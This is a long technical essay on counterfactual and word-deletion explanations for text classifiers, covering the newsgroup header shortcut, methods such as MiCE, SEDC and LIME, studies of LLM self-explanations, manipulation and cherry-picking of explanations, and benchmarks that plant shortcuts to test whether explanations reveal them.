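The pattern arises because the collection labels each review by the reviewer's star rating, with seven or more out of ten counting as positive and four or fewer as negative. A score in the text therefore usually reveals the label, as an Xref line does in a newsgroup post. MiCE's change from 7 to 4 replaced the lowest positive score with the highest negative one.

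A written score is evidence of what the reviewer thought, and it would be useful on any site where people write scores. The problem is that the classifier can give the score more weight than everything else in the review. It might then misjudge a review that praises the film but gives the soundtrack 4/10, and it can't use scores when reviewers leave them out.

Deleting "7/10" might not have revealed this. Without a score, the praise could have kept the review in the positive class, so a search by deletion would have had to remove many words of praise as well. Replacing the score can show that one number is enough to outweigh the rest of the text.

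### What a fluent rewrite leaves unclear

Most of MiCE's edits are much larger than that one. The average edit to an IMDB review in the test changes about 40 of its roughly 230 words or parts of words. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the new answer. In one RACE story, MiCE changed "two trips" to "tricks", which was relevant to the question of how often a character had flown, but it also changed "answered" to "said".

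Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits aren't necessarily minimal. A developer could check by undoing the changes one at a time and leaving each one undone if the classifier still gives the new answer. For 40 changes, this takes about 40 runs of the classifier. But a partly undone rewrite can be as broken as a sentence with a word deleted, so the check brings back some of the problem that rewriting was supposed to solve.

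There is also usually more than one way to rewrite a text. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 reviews where both changed the predictor's answer. People changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. A single rewrite shows only one way to reach the other class, so a shortcut can go unnoticed if the editor takes a different way.

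MiCE is also slow. After the first round, each round needs 180 new versions of the text and 180 runs of the predictor. Editing a film review took about 15 seconds on average.

Ross and colleagues describe Polyjuice, a 2021 system, as generating variations on a sentence without targeting a particular class. It can therefore be used with any classifier, but the user has to run the classifier on the variations and pick out those that change its prediction.

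### Changing the numbers instead of the text

A model like BERT turns a text into a vector x, a list of several hundred numbers, which the classifier takes as input. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) change this vector to what it might have been if the text had differed in one property, such as the gender of the person it describes. They therefore don't have to write a good sentence with that property changed.

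They first split x into two parts. A simple linear model can't predict the property from the first part, x⊥, any better than by always guessing the same thing. The second part, x∥, holds what such a model could use. They keep x⊥ as it is and replace x∥ with a new value,

x∥(z) = W(z) x⊥ + b(z),

where z is the desired value of the property. The matrix W(z) and the vector b(z) come from a regression on real texts that have this value. No search is necessary, and the calculation is cheap.

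In the newsgroup case, the property could be whether a post has an NNTP-Posting-Host line. The developer could compare the classifier's answers for the same post with and without it. The developer has to suspect a property first, so the method is better for testing a suspicion than for finding one. Another difficulty is that nearly all the posts with the line are about atheism, so the part of the vector that predicts the line would also contain information about the topic, and changing that part would change the topic information too.

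### Language models as editors for other classifiers

Large language models can write counterfactuals from an instruction alone, without the special training that MiCE's editor needs. GPT-4o wrote the edits for UNMASK this way.

A single attempt often fails, so *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback and has it revise its edit repeatedly. People preferred the results of the version with feedback in ordinary language to those of earlier methods. The earlier methods often changed only part of a name or phrase, which left the prediction unchanged, or inserted words that didn't fit the context.

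On sentence pairs like those in SNLI, feedback that pointed to the most important words, as measured by feature attribution, was less effective than other feedback. The paper concludes that changing only the most important words is often not enough to change how two sentences relate. This is a problem for explanations that consist of a short list of words, because whether one sentence contradicts another depends on how the words fit together, and there may be no small set of words that determines the answer.

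The developer can run the classifier on any edit to see whether the answer changes, so a poor editor wastes time but can't make the developer think the answer changed when it didn't. It can still mislead by changing more of the text than necessary, as MiCE does.

### Deleting words from a prompt

Deletion is also an option for large language models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) removes single words from prompts to two models, LLaMA and OLMo, and scores their output out of 100. For the prompt "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that", LLaMA's score was 6. Removing "Bell" lowered it to 0, but so did removing "is", "the", "of" or "foreign". If removing "the" has the same effect as removing "Bell", the cause is probably not the meaning of either word. The score may have dropped because the sentence was broken, or it may vary by a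 few points even when no word is removed.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

When the classifier is a large language model, the developer can ask it how the text would have to differ for its answer to change. In this test, the model classifies a text, edits it into a version that it would classify differently, and then classifies the edited version in a new conversation.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven open models and six datasets. These are their results for single sentences from film reviews (SST-2). The last column covers only the edits that worked.

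| Model | Edits that changed the answer | Share of the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 42% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 94% | 42% |
| Mistral, 7B | 84% | 76% |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 98% | 48% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 99% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen, 32B | 92% | 49% |

Most of the edits changed the model's answer, but they were large. Replacing half of a sentence with praise will change the answer of almost any sentiment classifier, including the model that made the edit, so the change reveals little about which words that model had relied on.

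On other tasks, the edits failed more often. When the models had to change a school math problem so that their answer became a given number, at most 13% of the edits worked. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six datasets, but size made no consistent difference for Mistral or Gemma.

After a request to edit math problems so that the answer would be a certain number, Mistral Small gave that number for 86% of its edited problems when it answered them in the same conversation, but for none of them in a new conversation. A developer who asks "and what would you answer now?" in the same conversation may therefore get agreement with the request instead of a real classification.

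Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how much larger the edits were than necessary. Nobody can do this exactly for free text, because there are too many possible edits to find the smallest. So they used short descriptions with two to four facts, such as the size of a house and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model had to say whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so they could have the model classify all of them and then look up the nearest house it had classified differently.

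The distance between two descriptions is the average difference per fact, where 1 is the largest possible. The overshoot is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the nearest description that would have worked. The experiment covered seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and used two ways of asking for an edit. The table gives averages over the seven models, with the overshoot calculated only for edits that worked.

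| Task | Any edit: worked | Any edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: worked | Smallest edit: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models were free to make any edit, they changed far more than they needed to. Asked to change a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the set, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, most edits were too small to change it. The models found the smallest edit about 15% of the time, and no model found it in more than 32% of cases on any task.

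The models trained to reason at length picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for them. Unstable answers don't explain the failures either, since 91% of Llama 3.3's failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The written reasoning of a DeepSeek model offers a better clue. In the 30 samples that Mayne and colleagues read, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited description, and it often wrote about the classifier as if it were some other system. But telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

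### Does size help?

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect of model size than Dehghanighobadi and colleagues did. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on sentence pairs from SNLI. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer 3% of the time, and the largest model's did so 82% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 17% and 94%. Across all their tests, this rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

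The larger models also made fairly small edits to film reviews. The largest Llama model changed about 12% of the text and the largest Qwen model about 22%. These reviews were longer than the single sentences in SST-2, so changing a few words altered a smaller percentage of the text. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't look for the smallest edit that would have worked, so their results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. All the models in the three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

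Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the models edited words that people had marked as evidence for the label. When editing film reviews, the largest Qwen model made 54% of its changes to such words, and the smallest made 29%. The researchers see a higher share as a sign of better explanations, but it is a poor measure for finding shortcuts, because no one would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism. If two models both relied on "Posting", the one that edited "Posting" would get a lower score than the one that edited "God".

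One of their results shows how this could happen. In one version of the test, the model first had to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. The largest Qwen model's explanations looked more sensible, because its edits became smaller and more of them fell on the words that people had marked. But the share of edits that changed its answer dropped from 94% to 83%, so the explanations were less often true of the model.

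## When does removing words miss a shortcut or blame the wrong word?

Deleting words can mislead even when broken sentences don't affect the classifier. A classifier that only counts words can handle a shortened post, but a search for minimal sets of words may still miss its shortcut or blame a harmless word.

### Backup evidence

Suppose a classifier labels a post "atheism" if it contains either "Posting", a word from the header, or "atheists", a word about the topic. If a post contains both, deleting "Posting" changes nothing, because the post still contains "atheists". A developer who tested only this post would conclude that the header doesn't matter. But the classifier labels any post containing "Posting" as "atheism", even if it's about something else.

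No single deletion lowers the score here, so SEDC has nothing to guide its search. It finds {Posting, atheists} only when it expands a set that contains exactly one of the two words. If the post has 159 distinct words and SEDC breaks ties at random, the chance of expanding such a set is about 1 in 80 per round, so a 50-round search fails slightly more than half the time.

Even when the search succeeds, the result is easy to misread. When the explanation is {Posting, atheists}, putting either word back restores the answer "atheism", so the classifier needed only one of them, not both. If a classifier did need both, because it takes the smaller of the two words' scores, SEDC would find two one-word explanations instead.

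| Classifier's rule | Minimal sets to remove | Smallest sets that are enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two scores | {Posting, atheists} | {Posting}, {atheists} |
| Smaller of the two scores | {Posting}, {atheists} | {Posting, atheists} |

The best remedy is to also search for the sets in the last column. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call these sufficient input subsets in *What made you do this?* and find them as follows.

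1. Remove words one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, until none are left.
2. Put the words back in reverse order until the score passes the threshold. These words are the first set.
3. Take that set out of the full document and repeat the process on the rest, until the rest no longer gets the same class.

In the example, the search first removes the 157 irrelevant words, since removing them doesn't change the prediction. It can then remove either of the two remaining words without changing the prediction. If it removes "atheists", the first set is {Posting}. The second pass finds {atheists}, and the search then stops. The two passes run the classifier 25,281 times, which takes about 25 seconds at a thousand runs a second.

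Carter and colleagues' method finds separate sets of words that are each enough for the classifier's prediction. For one beer review, it found three such sets for a positive prediction about the aroma. The sets never share a word, so a word that could support the prediction in several combinations appears in only one set. The method also tests the classifier on documents with almost all their words missing, which is how Feng and colleagues got confident answers to nonsense from neural networks. Carter and colleagues fill the gaps with average values from the data because they found that zeros affected the predictions more.

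### Evidence from absence

The absence of "Posting" is informative too. About 71% of the training posts without the word are from the Christianity group, compared with 56% of all training posts. A classifier can learn to treat a missing header as evidence of Christianity, and deleting words will not reveal this.

For example, suppose a linear model starts with a score of −0.6, adds 1.0 for "Posting" and 0.4 for "atheists", and subtracts 0.1 for "church". It predicts "atheism" when the score is above zero. A post from the Christianity group contains "atheists" and "church" but not "Posting".

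| Change to the post | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.3 | Christianity |
| delete "atheists" | −0.7 | Christianity |
| delete "church" | −0.2 | Christianity |
| delete both | −0.6 | Christianity |
| add "Posting" | 0.7 | **atheism** |

The answer is correct, but only because the post lacks a header word.

Martens and Provost designed their explanations for classes other than the default, which is the class a document gets when it contains no evidence for any other. Deletion can explain a default answer if the document contains words that count against the other class. Their method, SEDC, explained all 46 adult pages that their linear model had missed. Deleting "watch" and "bikini" moved one of them into the adult class. But when a document gets the default answer because it lacks evidence for another class, deleting words won't change the answer. The method of Carter and colleagues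 also returns no sets of words for a default answer.

Adding words can reveal a shortcut that depends on a word's absence. Testing every word in the 34,118-word vocabulary this way would take only about half a minute, but the results would include "atheism" and any other word with a large enough weight, most of them legitimate. It is better to add words that SEDC finds in the other class. For example, SEDC can find "Posting" in atheism posts, and adding it to Christianity posts then shows whether its absence mattered there.

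*What is Missing?* (2026) recommends something similar for image classifiers. Feature attributions for the predicted class miss most of the evidence a model takes from an object's absence, because that object usually isn't in the picture. The paper instead examines how the score for that class responds to pictures that contain the object. It warns that attributions can be noisy, so a negative attribution doesn't prove that the model uses the object's absence. For text, adding the word and running the classifier again is a more direct check.

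### Several explanations for one document

The four-word linear model gave both {Posting, Host} and {Host, god, moral} as explanations for the same post. If that model had started from −1.7 instead of −1.05, the post would have had three explanations: {Posting}, {Host} and {god, moral}. Someone who saw only {god, moral} would have no reason to suspect the header, although deleting either header word alone would change the answer.

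SEDC found an average of 25 explanations per web page for the linear model and 28 for the RBF model, counting explanations of every size. Martens and Provost take this as a sign that the pages contain a lot of redundant evidence.

Showing more explanations has limited value because many of them are nearly the same. The first three explanations for one adult page had seven words each and differed in only one, which was "ac", "access" or "all". A developer can get more variety by excluding the words of each explanation before searching for the next. In the example that starts from −1.7, this would produce {Posting}, then {Host}, then {god, moral}.

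If you already suspect the header, it is simpler to let SEDC delete only header words. If it finds a set of words whose removal changes the class, the classification depends on the header, even if many other explanations look sensible.

How useful varied explanations are depends on who receives them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests that several diverse explanations may help people more than the single closest one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compared ten algorithms on one credit applicant and got widely varying explanations. It notes that this variety can help data scientists debug their own company's model. The variety also lets a company choose what to tell the applicant.

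### Shortcuts that aren't words

Suppose the atheism posts in a collection are longer than the others, and a classifier has learned to label any post of more than 300 words "atheism". One post has 302 words and uses "morality" three times. Deleting "morality" leaves 299 words and changes the class, so {morality} is a valid and convincing explanation, even though the word mattered only because it added to the length. Replacing each "morality" with another word would show this, because the class would stay the same.

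SEDC would probably find no explanation of 30 words or fewer for a 2,000-word post. A missing explanation can therefore be a hint that the classifier relies on something spread over the whole text.

Ravuru and Srivastava's program UNMASK can find some of these shortcuts, because its patterns can use counts of words, list items or formatting marks. They ran its first stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten top patterns did not depend on particular words, and most concerned the length and formatting of the rejected answers. In the part about factual accuracy, headings helped predict which answer people preferred. There was no trained model to test, so these are spurious features rather than shortcuts.

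In another part, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this part may have no superficial clues, or may have clues their code can't express, such as writing style. A developer who suspects that a classifier recognizes authors by their style can hold out all the posts by some authors and see whether accuracy falls.

Feature hashing can make an explanation unreadable. Developers sometimes use it to save memory. A formula assigns each word to one of a fixed number of columns, so an explanation might consist of "column 51203", which could stand for "Posting" and several other words. If the original text is available, the developer can delete words from it before hashing and search as usual. Martens and Provost give an example where this isn't possible, in which someone irreversibly hashes the addresses of visited web pages for privacy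 before training a model on them. SEDC could still find a set of hashed addresses whose removal changes the class, but nobody could judge whether it was a good reason.

### Deliberate concealment

A model's owner may also want to hide a fault. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to do this on data about credit risk and violent crime. They imagine an auditor who checks whether two groups would have to change equally much to get a favorable prediction. The auditor's software starts from the data x of a person or community and adjusts the numbers step by step to find an x′ that makes

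λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here f(x′) is the predicted probability of the favorable outcome, d is the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between the two. This kind of search can stop at a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

Slack and colleagues trained the networks so that a counterfactual search from the real data ends far from its starting point, while a search from slightly altered data ends nearby. In one illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age. The auditor finds that both groups need changes of similar size to get a favorable prediction, but the owner can apply the alteration to one group so that its members need much smaller changes.

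The effect was largest for the search method proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. On the crime data, the average change needed was 35.7 for communities with a Black majority and 35.3 for the others. After the alteration, it fell to 1.8 for the others, a 20-fold reduction. The manipulated network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. With three other search methods, the reduction was between 2.3-fold and 4.5-fold, and on the credit data it was about twofold for all four methods. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search was an effective defense, leaving only a 1.2-fold reduction and lowering the manipulated network's accuracy to 75.3%.

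Little of this carries over directly to deleting words. The attack needs data that the owner can alter slightly and a gradient-based search, whereas SEDC removes whole words. Slack and colleagues didn't test the attack on text. For a two-class linear classifier, SEDC's first explanation is provably the smallest possible, so an owner can't make it longer than necessary.

The underlying weakness does apply to nonlinear text classifiers, though. SEDC also chooses its next step by local improvement, and the classifier that takes the larger of two scores offers no local improvement to follow. An owner could build such a classifier on purpose. They could also train a classifier to behave well on texts with missing words, which look different from real posts. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier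 work used this kind of trick on LIME and SHAP.

Hinns and colleagues mainly study a simpler way to hide a fault, which is to choose which explanation to show without changing the model. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

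Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could notice cherry-picked explanations, using a random forest trained on the Adult dataset. The model's owner avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. An auditor who repeated the stated procedure found no discrepancies for the first ten people and only eight among the first 100. Comparing the quality of the explanations didn't reliably reveal the cherry-picking either. In 25 of 100 comparisons between runs, explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than unrestricted ones, because the search is partly random. They therefore put more trust in fixed, reproducible procedures than in attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

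The owner of a text classifier should find it easy to cherry-pick explanations. When a document has many equally short explanations, an owner who promised to give the one with the fewest words could still choose the most innocent-looking. A fixed rule for breaking ties would usually remove that choice. Ramon and colleagues, for example, prefer the set of words that lowers the score most. An auditor who can run the classifier can test the header directly, without relying on the owner's explanations.

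### What follows from a sensible explanation

Suppose SEDC returns {god, moral} for an atheism post that also contains the header word "Posting". Removing "god" and "moral" changed the predicted class while "Posting" was still in the post, so "Posting" and the other remaining words together weren't enough for the classifier to predict "atheism". This rules out a classifier that predicts "atheism" whenever a post contains "Posting".

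In the linear model that starts from −1.7, {god, moral} is a correct explanation, but it doesn't show that "god" and "moral" were enough without the header. Deleting "Posting" alone changes the prediction, so the prediction is still right for the wrong reasons. The explanation also doesn't show how the classifier treats other posts.

We can answer these questions more directly by deleting parts of the text. Deleting the header shows whether this answer depends on it. Deleting the body and keeping the header shows whether the header alone is enough, which would expose the classifier that takes the larger of two scores.

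*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to prefer such tests to feature attributions. It proves that for many kinds of model, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. Running the model repeatedly can work better once the question is specific enough. But to ask a specific question, a developer must already suspect a particular shortcut, and a developer who has seen only sensible explanations may not.

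## How well do these explanations expose faults in controlled tests?

The newsgroup explanations exposed several header words, but nobody can tell how many other shortcuts they missed, because there is no complete list of the words a real classifier wrongly relies on. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data, or train a model simple enough that they can see which words it uses. They then know in advance what an explanation should reveal, and can check whether it does or whether a person reading it can identify the shortcut or words.

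### Planting a shortcut

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) call a planted shortcut a decoy. For a decoy to work, they say, the model has to adopt it, so it should be easier to learn than the real task or a much better guide to the label. It should also be reasonably common. They measure a decoy's coverage, the share of documents that contain it, and its productivity, the largest share of those documents that belong to a single class. By these measures "Posting" would make an excellent decoy, with 21.6% coverage in the training posts and 99% productivity.

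A decoy should also look natural. In one earlier dataset, researchers inserted the word "text" at random places in positive sentences from film reviews and "video" in negative ones, producing sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Anyone who reads a few of these will spot the decoy without an explanation, so the test shows little about what the explanation contributes.

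Idahl and colleagues made a subtler decoy by leaving out all the negative sentences that contained "movie". The remaining sentences were all genuine, but the word now appeared only in positive ones. A BERT model trained on this data was right on 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie", about chance. Checking for such a drop is essential because if the model hasn't learned the decoy, an explanation that leaves it out is correct, and the test would wrongly count it as a failure.

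### LIME against greedy word removal

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy procedure that they describe as similar to Martens and Provost's method. The procedure removes the words that contribute most to the predicted class, one at a time, until the class changes or ten words are gone. For a two-class linear model, it finds the same set of words as SEDC's first explanation, apart from ties, if removing ten words is enough to change the class. For other models, it is weaker than SEDC, which can go back and try another combination.

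The data were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew which words mattered to each model. The table shows the share of these words that each method recovered.

| Method | Logistic regression, books | Logistic regression, DVDs | Decision tree, books | Decision tree, DVDs |
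|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 17.4% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 17.4% |
| Greedy removal | 64.3% | 63.4% | 37.0% | 47.6% |
| LIME | 92.1% | 90.2% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

LIME does much better, but the measure favors it. LIME could list ten words, enough to name every word the model used, whereas greedy removal stops as soon as the class changes. In the linear model from earlier, "Posting" adds 0.9 to the score, "Host" 0.7, "god" 0.3 and "moral" 0.2, and the class changes once more than 1.05 is removed. Greedy removal would return {Posting, Host}, which is a correct minimum-size explanation but includes only half of the important words.

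Kalyvas and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what share of a model's edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. They did not measure what share of the marked words the edits covered, because that would reward larger edits.

The decision trees expose a real weakness, though, because changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this weakness and how much from stopping early.

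### Judging whether to trust a prediction

In the next test, a program simulated the user. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy, as if they were header words. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when all the marked words were removed from the review. Using only the explanation, the simulated user had to decide whether each prediction was trustworthy.

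With LIME, the simulated user subtracted the marked words' attributions from the total and distrusted the prediction if the result favored the other class. With greedy removal, it distrusted the prediction if the explanation contained any marked word. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this second rule because greedy removal doesn't show how much each word contributes.

The F1 score for these verdicts combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of deserving predictions that were trusted. Across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 92 and 97, greedy removal between 45 and 58, and random words between 14 and 15.

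The rule put greedy removal at a disadvantage. A ten-word explanation has only a 5.6% chance of containing no marked word (0.75 to the tenth power), so the simulated user would distrust nearly every prediction with a long explanation, regardless of how the model made it. This explains most of the very low score for random words.

An alternative is to distrust a prediction only if every word in the explanation is marked. This is the closest equivalent of the rule for LIME, because removing only some of the words in a minimal set never changes the class. The table shows the result of applying both rules to the four-word post, with {Posting, Host} as the explanation.

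| Marked words | Class without them | Correct verdict | Distrust if any word is marked | Distrust if all words are marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| god | atheism | trust | trust | trust |
| Host | atheism | trust | **distrust** | trust |
| Posting, moral | Christianity | distrust | distrust | **trust** |
| Posting, Host | Christianity | distrust | distrust | distrust |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. If each of the four words has a 25% chance of being marked, the any-word rule gives the wrong verdict 28% of the time and the all-words rule 9% of the time. But the any-word rule errs by raising false alarms and the all-words rule by missing faults, so someone looking for shortcuts might still prefer the any-word rule.

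The low F1 scores show that a minimal set alone is a poor basis for deciding how much a prediction depends on suspicious words, but they don't show that greedy removal picked the wrong words. LIME's numbers make that dependence easy to estimate. A developer with access to the classifier can instead measure it directly by deleting the suspicious words and checking how the prediction changes.

### Choosing between two models

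The third simulation is closer to a real search for shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features, in effect made-up words, to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. A review containing one of these words therefore had a two in three chance of belonging to the class where the word was more common in the validation data, and an even chance in the test data.

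They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user saw explanations for a limited number of validation reviews, marked any artificial words in them, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with greedy removal, however many explanations the user saw.

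This is one of the few planted-shortcut tests of anything like a counterfactual explanation, and greedy removal lost the comparison. However, the test used forests, where deleting one word at a time works least well, and the simulated user again judged predictions as in the trust test. The result is weak evidence about linear models, for which the search is guaranteed to find a smallest set of words to delete.

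It also mattered which reviews the user saw. Ribeiro and colleagues compared a random selection with one made by an algorithm called submodular pick. The algorithm gives each word an importance based on its attributions across all reviews. To avoid repeating the same few words, it then repeatedly adds the review whose explanation adds the most total importance from words not yet covered. LIME combined with submodular pick did best, especially when the user saw only a few explanations.

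### What crowd workers noticed

Ribeiro and colleagues used the atheism and Christianity posts again for a test with people. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who knew the basics about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six posts with explanations from two classifiers side by side, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. One relied on headers, and the other was the cleaned version that had done better on web pages. Explanations had at most six words, and each condition had 100 workers.

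With greedy removal and randomly selected posts, 68% of the workers chose the cleaned classifier. With LIME and submodular pick, 89% did. For the other two combinations, the figures were 75% and 80%. All four combinations did clearly better than guessing, which would give 50%, and better than relying on held-out accuracy, which is higher for the wrong classifier. Most workers said they chose based on which classifier used more meaningful words.

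Explanations by word removal can therefore help people without technical training reject a classifier that relies on headers. LIME did better under both ways of selecting posts, perhaps partly because it showed more words. SEDC's explanations for newsgroup posts averaged two or three words, so workers in the greedy condition may have seen half as many words as workers in the LIME condition, and had fewer chances to notice something odd. Showing two or three different sets of words per post in the greedy condition would have tested this.

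The task was also easier than a developer's. The workers knew that one classifier was better and could compare the two, while a developer usually has one model and no reason to think anything is wrong with it.

Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to that situation in another experiment, which used images. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 people with a background in machine learning and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they showed them the same pictures with LIME explanations and asked again.

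| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to think. Twelve people had suspected the background before seeing them, probably because the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

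### Which documents people see

Idahl and colleagues object that experiments like these often show people only documents in which the fault is visible. In practice someone has to find those documents first. Their "movie" decoy shows up clearly, but only in explanations of sentences that contain "movie", and it affects less than 3.3% of the sentences.

About a fifth of the atheism and Christianity posts contain "Posting". Someone who reads explanations for six random posts has a 74% chance of seeing at least one post with the word. For the "movie" decoy, the chance is 18% at best, and a reader would need about 90 random sentences to raise it to 95%. The newsgroup study was therefore a favorable case, even with randomly selected posts.

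Idahl and colleagues propose a shared collection of models verified to be faulty, which researchers could use to measure whether people find a fault and how quickly. They give examples from one attribution method but include no experiment with people.

A planted shortcut even rarer than "movie" can greatly lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in IMDB film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor with the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive test reviews from 84% to 54%. Replacing the original actor with the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative test reviews from 70%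 to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the wrong actor.

At a frequency of 0.3%, a developer who read explanations for 100 random training reviews would have about a one in four chance of seeing either name. Eshuijs and colleagues report that their attribution method detects these shortcuts by tracing the label back to the words through the parts of the network that react to the names. They didn't test counterfactual explanations, but they measured the damage by swapping the names, which is a counterfactual change.

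### Tokens that decide the label

The most systematic tests on text come from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They invented special tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", and inserted them in copies of real texts. The tokens alone decided the label of these copies, whatever the text said. They planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
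- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the class.

The last two types imitate written ratings in film reviews, where "3" means little unless "out of 10" follows it.

Bastings and colleagues added the altered texts to the original training data, which made it 20% larger, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on only the original data scored 50%, so the models trained on the altered texts must have been using the tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

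They then checked whether feature attributions ranked the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of top places that went to the right tokens in IMDB reviews. There is one top place for a single token and two for the other types.

| Attribution method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
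| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first method, gradient size, measures how much the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. The second multiplies this sensitivity by the numbers themselves, and the third averages it over steps from a blank text to the real one. No method was best for both models. Gradient size worked very well for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Methods that did well on single tokens didn't always do well on pairs.

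Small choices in the setup mattered as much as the choice of method. Summarizing BERT's gradients by their average instead of their size lowered the score for single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another study, which used the average, found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. LIME also did worse on average when it deleted words than when it replaced them with a marker for unknown words, which suggests that any method that explains neural models by deleting words may have the same problem.

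Bastings and colleagues didn't test counterfactual explanations or human readers, and their design would need some changes to test minimal sets. They assigned the classes at random, so in about half of the test reviews the token indicates the same class as the rest of the review. Deleting the token from one of these reviews would probably leave the class unchanged. Another of their test sets would be fairer, because its shortcut always contradicts the original label, so deleting a single token should usually change the class.

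The scoring would also have to change. Deleting either token of an ordered pair destroys the order, so a minimal set would contain only one of them. The current measure requires both tokens, so this correct explanation would get half the full score.

### False alarms and faults nobody suspects

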